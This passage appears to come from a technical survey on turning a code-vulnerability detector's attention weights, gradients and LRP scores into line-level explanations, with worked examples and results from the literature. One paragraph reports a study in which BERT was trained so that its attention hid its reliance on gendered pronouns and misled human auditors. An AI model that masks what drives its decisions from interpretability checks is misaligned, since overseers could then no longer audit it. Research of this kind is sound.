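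The largest weight in the table above is the 0.7 that token 2 gives to token 3, so with k = 2 the method selects tokens 2 and 3. The method treats attention given and attention received alike, so it selects token 2 even though that token receives only 0.6 in total. If the labelled tokens were 3 and 4, the whole of line B, the method would find one of the two. The value of k comes from the labels, which is fine for a comparison but means the method can't locate flaws in new code.

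Steenhoek and colleagues used potentially vulnerable statements as labels and measured each attention head's overlap with them using the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Most heads scored between 20% and 30%. Every detector had some heads at around 15%, while the best heads reached 40% on BigVul and 50% on D2A. The low-scoring heads may track something else, such as punctuation or the distance between tokens.

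Reporting only the best of CodeBERT's 144 attention heads can mislead, because the highest of 144 scores will look good even if none of the heads has learned anything about flaws. A fairer approach is to choose the head on one set of functions and report its overlap with the known vulnerable lines on another.

Researchers can also choose heads without any line labels. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) ranks a language model's heads by how much the concentration of their attention differs between functions the model correctly flags as vulnerable and functions it correctly passes. It measures concentration by the largest weight and by entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly. In all the top-ranked heads, attention was more concentrated for the functions without a flaw. The study concludes that these heads detect signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and that the model predicts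 a vulnerability partly because such signs are missing.

If so, the heads that best separate the two groups would be poor at locating the vulnerable line, because a missing check has no tokens for them to attend to. But function length could also explain part of the result. Attention in a longer function is spread over more tokens, so if the vulnerable functions were longer, their weights would look less concentrated for that reason alone.

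### Assigning tokens to lines

Splitting at newlines works only if the input still has them. Steenhoek and colleagues wanted to give all four of their models the same text, so they joined the tokens of each program with single spaces. For `parse_record`, the function with the unchecked `memcpy`, the result begins like this:

```c
int parse_record ( const char * src , size_t n ) { char buf [ 64 ] ; size_t len = ...
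```

This rarely changes what the program does, apart from cases such as preprocessor macros, but it removes every line boundary. Steenhoek and colleagues didn't need the boundaries because they compared tokens with tokens. But anyone computing line scores by splitting such an input at newlines would get a single line containing the whole function.

It's safer to record which line each piece of code came from before removing the whitespace, and to carry the line numbers through the tokenizer, than to put the newlines back before scoring. A detector trained on text without newlines would find the restored ones unfamiliar. Recording line numbers also helps with ordinary inputs, because a tokenizer may merge two newlines into one token, and a program that counts newline tokens then gets the line numbers wrong after a blank line.

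A program that ends a line at each newline naturally counts the newline token as part of the line before it. *SPLASH* (2026), which scores generated code for security errors, instead assigns each token to the statement that contains the first non-blank character at or after the token's start, so a newline or an indent belongs to the code that follows. It does this because a missing check often shows up in the score of the whitespace where the check should have been.

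*SPLASH* uses a different kind of token score, but the rule for assigning newline tokens to lines also matters for attention, because heads often give large weights to punctuation and other tokens with little content. If a newline receives a large share of the attention, the rule determines which of two neighbouring lines gets it. This can turn a hit into a miss when the labelled line is line 4 and the detector's top lines are 3 and 5. Another solution is to discard newline tokens along with the special tokens and report whether the ranking changes.

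Step 5 removes the attention that special tokens receive but keeps the attention they give. The start marker has no source line, so the attention it receives can't be assigned to one. The attention it gives should stay, since the prediction depends on it.

### Adding, averaging or taking the maximum

Summing token scores favours long lines even when the attention carries no information. If a head spreads its attention evenly, every token receives a total of 1, so a line's sum equals its number of tokens. Names that the tokenizer splits add to this effect. For example, `unPremulSkImageToPremul` becomes eight tokens and counts eight times as much as a name kept whole.

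*SPLASH* derives a similar result for noisy scores. If each token's score is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the program adds up only the positive values, the expected total for n tokens is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, n \approx 0.4\,\sigma n$$

The derivation is for whole programs, but the same arithmetic applies to lines. A line of 25 tokens would have an expected total of about 10σ and a line of five tokens about 2σ, even if neither line contained any real signal.

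Averaging removes this advantage but creates a different problem. Suppose a function contains these three lines:

| Line | Attention its tokens receive | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long line with one prominent token | 6 once, 0.5 nineteen times | 15.5 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Long line with no prominent token | 0.9 twenty times | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Closing brace | 1.2 once | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

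Summing the attention weights in each line ranks the line with no prominent token first, averaging them ranks the closing brace first, and taking the maximum ranks the line with the prominent token first, although the detector and its attention weights are the same in all three cases.

*FLARE* (2026) compared the mean with the maximum for scoring lines. Its diagnostic model gives each token in a program a suspicion score, and a language model then uses the line scores to help repair the program. Taking the maximum on each line instead of the mean raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 59.43% to 65.14% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark and from 62.54% to 69.65% on BigCodeBench. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the score of one faulty token among many harmless ones.

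This is only indirect evidence about line scores computed from attention. The scores in *FLARE* come from a model trained to find faults, so a single high score probably indicates a fault. But a semicolon can have a high attention total, and taking the maximum would then give the whole line that score. The comparison also leaves out the sum, which both LineVul and Pintore and colleagues use.

Steenhoek and colleagues first average the scores of the pieces that make up each name or symbol, so that `unPremulSkImageToPremul` gets one score instead of eight. Adding up these averages on each line would stop long names from inflating the line's score, though lines with many short symbols would still tend to score higher.

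The sum is a reasonable default because it allows comparison with earlier work, but the same table should also report the mean. If a detector does well only with the sum, line length may be the reason. Lines with function calls and arithmetic tend to be long, and many flaws occur in them. A simple control is to score every line by its token count alone and see how much of the overlap with known vulnerable lines remains.

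### Functions that don't fit

CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, of which 510 can be code, and any code beyond that never reaches the detector. Pintore and colleagues report that 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions (40%) in their BigVul test were too long. The limit is common in this research. Steenhoek and colleagues applied it to all four of their models, and Kalouptsoglou and colleagues cut long functions at the same point.

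When the input is truncated, lines after the cutoff can't receive a score, and a line split by the cutoff receives only a partial score because some of its tokens are missing. Most scoring programs then give the missing lines a score of zero, as if the detector had processed them and given them no attention.

The figure of 426 counts every function that was too long, including those whose labelled lines all come before the cutoff. The number of functions that lost a labelled line is therefore lower, and more useful to report. Some of these functions will have lost all their labelled lines, so their overlap will be zero however good the detector is.

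That zero is accurate in one sense, because a detector that classifies a function as vulnerable without having received any of the labelled lines must have used something else. But the zero results from the input limit, so it provides no evidence about which lines the detector would have used if it had received the whole function. Averaging these cases with the rest mixes two reasons for low overlap. A clearer report would give separate averages for functions that fit within the limit and functions that don't.

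The same cut also affects fine-tuning. If a long function has its flaw near the end, the cut removes the flaw but the function is still labeled "vulnerable". The detector can fit the example only by using some other feature, so training on long functions may increase the reliance on spurious cues that the comparison is meant to detect.

Splitting a long function into pieces gives every line a score, but each piece has its own prediction and attention weights. No attention passes between the pieces, so a detector can't connect code that reads a length in one piece with code that copies data in the next.

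### Rescaling to 0–1

Attention totals depend on the number of heads and rows, so different detectors produce scores on different scales. There are two common ways to put them on the same one:

$$s'_l = \frac{s_l}{\max s} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s'_l = \frac{s_l - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

Suppose four lines have scores of 12, 8, 6 and 4. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Both methods keep the same ranking, so the choice between them doesn't affect a measure that uses only the top few lines.

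Detection Alignment uses the scores themselves, so it changes with the rescaling method. If the labelled line is the one that scores 6, Detection Alignment is 0.17 after dividing by the maximum and 0.10 after rescaling by the range. This gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors that Pintore and colleagues report. They say they rescale line scores to between 0 and 1 but don't give the formula, so a new result is comparable with theirs only if it uses the same method as their code.

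Rescaling by the range always sets the lowest line to 0, even if its score was close to the others. In a function with two lines, any two different scores become 0 and 1. Rescaling by the range also divides by zero when all lines have the same score. Dividing by the maximum avoids both problems and keeps the proportions between lines, so it seems the better choice for attention, which is never negative. Gradient and propagation methods can produce negative scores, and Pintore and colleagues also tried summing absolute values, which gave very similar results.

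Neither formula determines how many lines the detector relied on. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues point out that such scores rank every line in the function without indicating where a reviewer should stop. A comparison with labelled lines therefore has to set a cut-off or use a measure that accepts graded scores.

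## Why attention weights can misstate what drove a prediction

Line scores computed from attention are evidence of what drove a detector's prediction only if a large weight means a large influence on that prediction. Researchers have disputed whether it does since 2019. Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, so their results apply only partly to CodeBERT.

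### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks with a single attention layer. A recurrent network turned each word into a vector, the attention layer gave each vector one weight, and the model used the weighted sum to make its prediction. The tasks included rating film reviews, sorting news articles and identifying diabetes patients from hospital records.

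They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When the network processed each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Agreement was probably lower with a recurrent network because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector before the attention layer weights the vectors.

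Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". Alternative weights that emphasised "was" produced the same output, 0.01. For many texts, they found alternatives that differed from the original weights about as much as their measure allows.

Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights usually had little effect on predictions, but it did change predictions for diabetes patients. They suggest this is because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. If a vulnerability detector relies mainly on a few function names, its attention weights may also be more informative than the general result implies.

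Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained network might never produce the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found, because they had searched for them separately for each text without changing the rest of the network. An average film review in their data has 179 weights and the output is one number, which means that many combinations of weights will give the same output.

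Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, although its attention weights differed by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes words separately. This model reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights also did better than the alternative ones on two of the other three datasets.

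This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that favour useful words. However, a word can be useful across a dataset without having determined a particular prediction, and a line score has to reflect what determined that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that anyone who wants a single faithful explanation should be cautious because alternative weights exist.

"Attention is not not Explanation" reports that some tasks don't need attention at all. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights reached an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. A similar check on a vulnerability detector would be to replace one layer's weights with equal weights. If the predictions don't change, that layer's weights are a poor basis for line scores.

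Alternative weights may be easy to find for vulnerability detection, since the task reduces hundreds of tokens to a yes or no. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a network to produce alternative weights worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

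Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer and checked whether the decision changed. In networks that weight whole sentences, they removed either the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. This may be partly because several sentences can each be enough to identify the topic. Similarly, a code model could still flag a function with three unsafe `sprintf` calls after one of them is removed from the attention layer.

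Serrano and Smith also removed items one by one until the decision changed, once in order of attention weight and once in order of gradient. In every network that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Redundancy doesn't explain this result. In networks without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith didn't test multi-head attention, the kind that transformers use.

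### What carries over to transformers

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, the 2018 transformer language model whose design CodeBERT follows. In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a short biography. It reached 100% accuracy with the pronouns and 72.8% without them, so it clearly relied on the pronouns.

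They then added a penalty to the training objective for attention to the pronouns:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{j \in I} a_j\Bigr)$$

Here, $I$ is the set of pronouns, $a_j$ is the attention to token $j$, and $λ$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero when the pronouns receive almost no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. With $λ$ at 0.1, average attention to the pronouns fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. BERT was still relying on the pronouns, even though its attention weights no longer showed it.

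Manipulated attention weights can also mislead people. In a similar experiment with a recurrent network that predicted occupations, three participants judged from highlighted words whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although the network relied on gender in both cases.

The experiment shows that a model can give a line almost no attention and still depend on it, which matters most when a detector's developer knows that someone will audit its attention. Ordinary detectors are trained without such a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how often attention is misleading in practice.

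*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a transformer head's output doesn't determine its attention weights once the input has sufficiently more tokens than each value vector has entries. For example, if three tokens have the single-entry value vectors 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce an output of 2.

- Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.
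- Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.

The middle token has the largest weight in one case and the smallest in the other, but the rest of the network receives the same number. CodeBERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a function of 300 tokens there are at least 300 − 64 − 1 = 235 independent ways to shift a head's weights without changing its output.

The proof means that some of the differences between line scores may have no effect on the prediction. It doesn't make the weights meaningless, because the detector still computes only one set. Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as inputs grew towards 128 tokens, a length that many C functions far exceed.

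### The size of the vector behind the weight

Because a head multiplies each token's vector by its weight, a large weight on a short vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, the output for position i is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token j's value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. They measure a token's contribution by the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, not by $a_{ij}$ alone. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, a semicolon on line 3 and `strcpy` on line 4, and the vectors have two entries:

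| Token | Weight | Vector | Length of vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `;` on line 3 | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| `strcpy` on line 4 | 0.2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The semicolon has four times the weight of `strcpy`, but `strcpy` contributes 2.5 times as much to the output. Line scores based on the weights would put line 3 first, and scores based on the weighted vectors would put line 4 first.

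Kobayashi and colleagues measured these vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The vectors' lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for the head, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It is large for BERT's separator, a special token that marks the end of each text segment, because separators had large weights but short vectors, which cancelled most of the weights' effect. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words.

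Frequent words also had shorter vectors, but their weights were not noticeably smaller. The same might be true of brackets, semicolons and common keywords in code. If so, raw weights would overstate the contribution of these tokens on every line.

In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) repeated the analysis on CodeBERT with 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The start and end markers received more attention on average than any other kind of token. But they contributed less than identifiers and special symbols when contribution was measured by the length of the weighted vector.

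Saad and Sharma also checked whether strong connections between tokens follow the structure of the code. They counted a connection as a match if the two tokens had the same parent in the syntax tree, which represents how a program's parts nest. In the second layer, the best head matched 83.4% of the time using weighted vectors and 54.8% using attention weights. In the last layer, the figures were 48.1% and 37.4%. Attention weights did slightly better in a few layers.

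The comparison isn't entirely fair. Saad and Sharma counted a connection as strong if it exceeded 0.3, after rescaling the vector lengths to between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0.3 on rescaled lengths may select a different number of connections from the same cut-off on weights, and that alone could change the percentages. The model also wasn't trained to detect vulnerabilities, which is a different task from following syntax. Their result on the markers depends less on these choices and is more relevant to line scores.

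To use this correction in the comparison with labelled lines, replace the attention a token receives with

$$r_j = \sum_i \Bigl\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) \Bigr\rVert$$

and combine the tokens into lines as before, using only the marker's row in the last layer. The inner sum adds the heads' vectors before taking the length, because two heads can make opposite contributions that cancel out.

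Vector length ignores direction. If two tokens have equal weights and vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4), each appears to contribute a lot, but their contributions cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. Weighted vectors fix a clear error in the raw weights, but they still describe only one layer, not the whole decision.

### When a position no longer stands for one token

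After the first layer, attention to the position of `memcpy` is no longer attention to `memcpy` alone, because the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the token originally at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Their inputs averaged 58 tokens, and a longer function has more tokens that can mix.

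However, a simple linear transformation could still recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors, and most of the added information came from nearby tokens. If CodeBERT behaves similarly, mixing would often move a score by only a line or two, but that is still enough to turn a hit into a miss.

First-layer scores, such as LineVul's, avoid the mixing but leave out the later layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention from those layers back to the original tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers:

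$$R^{(l)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the table for layer l, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, which adds each position's previous vector to the output of the attention heads. The formula assumes that half of each new vector comes from this connection.

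As an example, suppose a model has two layers and three positions: the start marker, token A on line 4 and token B on line 5. In layer 2, only the marker's row of attention weights affects the prediction.

| | To marker | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from marker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, from A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, from B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, from marker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

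In layer 2, the marker gives most of its attention to B, so raw weights rank line 5 first. But in layer 1, position B gives 0.9 of its attention to A. If we multiply the tables without the residual connection, A's share is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.81 and B's is 0.10, so line 4 ranks first.

These scores depend heavily on how much of each vector is assumed to come from the residual connection. If half does, A and B both get about 0.25. If 60% does, A gets 0.18 and B gets 0.23, so line 5 ranks first again. The right percentage can't be determined from the attention weights, and it can differ between layers and tokens.

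Rollout also assumes that vectors combine in proportion to their attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out, so it too ignores differences in vector length. It also averages the heads, so a head that contributes little counts as much as one that contributes a lot.

The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It calculates the most that could flow between the marker's final position and each input token. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so in the example the route to A through B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, can carry only 0.8. Without residual connections, A's total is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 and B's is 0.3. Each total is a separate maximum, so they don't have to add up to 1.

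Flow takes a lot of computation for code. Abnar and Zuidema describe the computation as proportional to $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, the formula for flow gives a figure about three million times as large as the one for rollout.

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports the finding that attention flow agrees better with gradients than raw attention does. This makes attention flow a reasonable improvement on raw weights from later layers. But the capacities it uses describe how much information could pass along a route, and a detector may make little use of what arrives.

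### Attention to markers and punctuation

Softmax makes each position's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token holds information useful to the head. Heads often put the excess weight on tokens with little content. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. Changing this attention had little effect on the model's output, so they suggested it works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. The short separator vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured fit this explanation.

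The tokens that receive the most attention vary by layer. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Clark and colleagues found that attention favoured the start marker in early layers, the separator in middle layers, and full stops and commas in the last layers. In CodeBERT, Saad and Sharma found that attention to the start marker peaked in layers 2 to 4 and attention to the end marker in layers 5 to 7. By contrast, *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) had reported that identifiers in code received more attention than special tokens. It's therefore worth measuring how much attention each type of token receives in the detector under study.

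More recent language models often use the first token in the same way, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token attracts attention even when it is an ordinary word, and that its value vector is unusually short. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that some models use several of the first tokens as sinks, possibly because their training texts didn't all begin with the same token.

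Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from mixing information across tokens too much. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a particular circuit, but reports that other models have sinks even though they lack one or another of the circuit's components. A correction for sinks that works for one detector may therefore fail for another.

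Line scores usually leave out the attention that markers receive, which removes the largest sinks. It's then better not to rescale each row to add up to 1 again. If an idle head gives 0.95 of a row to the end marker and 0.05 to code, it adds only 0.05 to the line scores without rescaling, but rescaling makes it count as much as a head that gave all its attention to code.

Punctuation is harder to deal with because it belongs to a line. Suppose a head gives equal attention to every bracket, comma, semicolon and brace in `parse_record`, the function with the unchecked `memcpy`, and none to anything else. The line scores would then be the number of punctuation marks:

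| Line | Code | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int parse_record(const char *src, size_t n) {` | 4 |
| 2 | `char buf[64];` | 3 |
| 3 | `size_t len = read_len(src);` | 3 |
| 4 | `memcpy(buf, src + 4, len);` | 5 |
| 5 | `return handle(buf, n);` | 4 |
| 6 | `}` | 1 |

Line 4, the labelled line, ranks first because `memcpy` has three arguments. If the tokenizer merges `);` into one token, lines 1 and 4 tie for first. In both cases, the head provides no information about the missing check.

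Removing all punctuation would discard too much. English commas contributed little in BERT, but Saad and Sharma found that special symbols contributed more than the markers in CodeBERT, plausibly because brackets and braces determine a program's structure. Weighted vectors are better because they discount a symbol only when its vector is short.

If a detector's underlying model uses the first token as an attention sink, the function's signature may get a high score regardless of its content. Researchers can check for this by computing average scores by line number for vulnerable and harmless functions. If line 1 ranks near the top in both groups, they should report results with and without the first few tokens. The signature may still deserve a high score for other reasons, such as an argument type that the detector associates with flaws.

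### What happens outside the attention weights

The attention weights are the same whichever answer they are supposed to explain. In a detector built on CodeBERT, the final layer turns the marker's vector h into a probability of "vulnerable":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Changing the signs of w and b turns p into 1 − p. This reverses every prediction except those with p = 0.5, but it doesn't change any attention weight in the network. Line scores based only on those weights also stay the same, so they can't show whether a line raised or lowered p.

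Suppose a function checks the length before one copy but not before another, and the model flags the function as vulnerable. The check may receive a lot of attention because it lowers the probability of "vulnerable", while the unchecked copy raises it by more. Someone reading the line scores would mistake the check for the reason the function was flagged. This could realistically happen, since *Dissecting the Black Box* found heads that seemed to detect signs of safety.

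Fine-tuning adjusts the queries and keys to reduce classification errors, so attention weights may be higher for tokens that help to separate vulnerable from harmless functions. But a token's weight still doesn't show whether that token pushed the prediction for a particular function towards "vulnerable" or "harmless".

The weights also omit the residual connections. If the marker collects information about `memcpy` in layer 3, the residual connections can carry it to layer 12. The marker may then give `memcpy` almost no attention in the last layer, even though the prediction depends on it. The marker's row is the only one in the last layer that affects the prediction, but it includes only information that arrives in that layer.

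Residual connections also make a token's attention to itself a misleading measure of its importance. Clark and colleagues found that most heads in BERT give little attention to the current token, but that token may still be important because the residual connection already preserves its vector.

After the attention heads, every layer applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. In CodeBERT, this network holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. It can strengthen or suppress the information the heads have gathered at that position. Suppose the heads bring information from both `read_len` and `memcpy` to position B. The feed-forward network could respond strongly only when both are present, and no attention weight would record that combination.

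Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only the attention step and leave the rest of the transformer to later work. Pintore and colleagues warn that attention alone often misses part of a model's behaviour. They add scores from AttnLRP and integrated gradients, two methods that start from the model's output.

### How these errors change the overlap

How misplaced attention affects the overlap depends on where it falls. In the table below, the labelled line is line 4 of `parse_record`. A sound detector relies on the unchecked copy, and an unsound one relies on something unrelated to the flaw.

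| Source of error | Low overlap in a sound detector | High overlap in an unsound detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that can shift without effect | Weight with no effect falls on other lines | Weight with no effect falls on line 4 |
| Vector length | `memcpy` has a small weight and a long vector | `memcpy` has a large weight and a short vector |
| Mixing of tokens | Information about the copy reaches the marker through line 5 | A position on line 4 carries a cue from line 5, such as the name `handle` |
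| Sinks | Attention collects on braces or the signature | Attention collects on the brackets and commas of the call |
| No reference to the answer | A harmless-looking line gets a high score for lowering the probability | Line 4 gets a high score although it lowered the probability |
| Paths outside attention | The marker collected the evidence in an earlier layer | A feed-forward network suppresses what came from line 4 |

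Errors that vary from function to function mostly move the overlap closer to what uninformative scores would get, which makes a sound detector look worse. Vector length may often cause this kind of error for ordinary tokens, since Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no relation between length and attention weight for those tokens.

Sinks are a more serious problem for interpreting high overlap, because they can raise the scores of the same kinds of line in every function, and averaging over a thousand functions doesn't remove this bias. If the labelled lines tend to contain long calls, which have a lot of punctuation, an unsound detector can appear to rely on the flaw throughout the dataset. High overlap from raw attention should therefore be compared with the results from both punctuation counts and weighted vectors.

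## Scoring lines by other methods and checking the scores by deletion

Unlike attention weights, other attribution methods start from the detector's answer, usually its score for "vulnerable", and divide it among the tokens. A token's score is positive if it pushed the detector towards "vulnerable" and negative if it pushed the other way.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest of these methods, saliency, scores a token by its gradient. This fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency gives the input a score of 0 even though the input raised the output to 1. The output of a detector that assigns 99% probability to its answer can level off in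 the same way, so that no small change to `memcpy` affects it.

Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 to 1 along the path. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a number of points on the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, four evenly spaced points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

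The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from approximation error. If the sum is clearly off, the calculation needs more steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the error within 5%. Each step requires a gradient, so 50 steps for each of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the BigVul test by Pintore and colleagues would take 52,750 gradient calculations.

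In a code model, x is the list of token vectors. The method scores each of a vector's 768 entries and adds these scores to get the token's score. Pintore and colleagues suggest a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline. They use Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses the steps' positions and weights so that fewer steps are needed. Their printed formula for token scores leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$, without which the scores don't add up to the change in the output. Their general definition includes the factor, so the omission is probably a misprint, but an implementation based on the paper needs to include it.

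The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the prediction itself. Suppose a detector gives a function a probability of 0.95. If the baseline gets 0.05, the line scores add up to the difference, 0.90. If the baseline gets 0.90, they add up to only 0.05, which might consist of +0.30 for one line and −0.25 for another. Rescaling the line scores to run from 0 to 1 hides this problem, because the top line gets a 1 in both cases.

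Padding may not be a neutral input for a vulnerability detector. An attention mask normally hides padding from the other positions, so a detector that has to process 300 padding vectors may output almost any probability. The points along the path are also unusual inputs, because a vector halfway between `memcpy` and padding doesn't correspond to any token. It is therefore sensible to record the detector's probability for the baseline and repeat the scoring with a second baseline, such as a sequence of mask tokens. If the top-scoring lines change, the scores depend on the baseline as well as on the detector.

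### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every input token has a share. It needs no baseline. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the output. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2.

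Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they apply softmax. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for these steps. Where a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, half the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. The weights' half then passes back through softmax:

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Bigl(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Bigr)$$

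Here $z_i$ is the scaled product of query and key for token i, $a_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and R is relevance. For example, products of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If those weights have relevance of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the products have relevance of 2 × (0.8 − 0.67) = 0.26, 1 × (0.1 − 0.24) = −0.14, and 0. The first token gets a positive score because the relevance of its attention weight exceeds the weight itself.

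The total has also fallen from 1 to 0.12. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules as conserving relevance, but this step doesn't conserve it, so the token scores need not add up to the output.

You et al. found a more basic problem with the halving rule. For y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, a network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the inputs relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always produce the same output, and setting any one input to zero makes that output zero. Integrated gradients would give both networks the same scores, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

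An older variant skips softmax and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. In BERT models that classify reviews, You et al. found that this variant matched the effect of removing single tokens better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or insert many tokens. Skipping softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. *Revisiting LRP* adds that these methods ignore how a transformer encodes token positions, so they lose some relevance.

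AttnLRP needs access to the network's internal values and a rule for every type of layer, but Achtibat and colleagues report that it takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. They also found it more faithful than existing methods on general language models such as LLaMa 2 and on vision transformers. Its faithfulness on a vulnerability detector needs to be tested separately.

Studies of code often use two other methods, DeepLift and SHAP. DeepLift also passes scores backwards, but it bases them on the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. SHAP estimates a token's average effect on the output across many combinations of present and absent tokens, so it needs only the detector's outputs.

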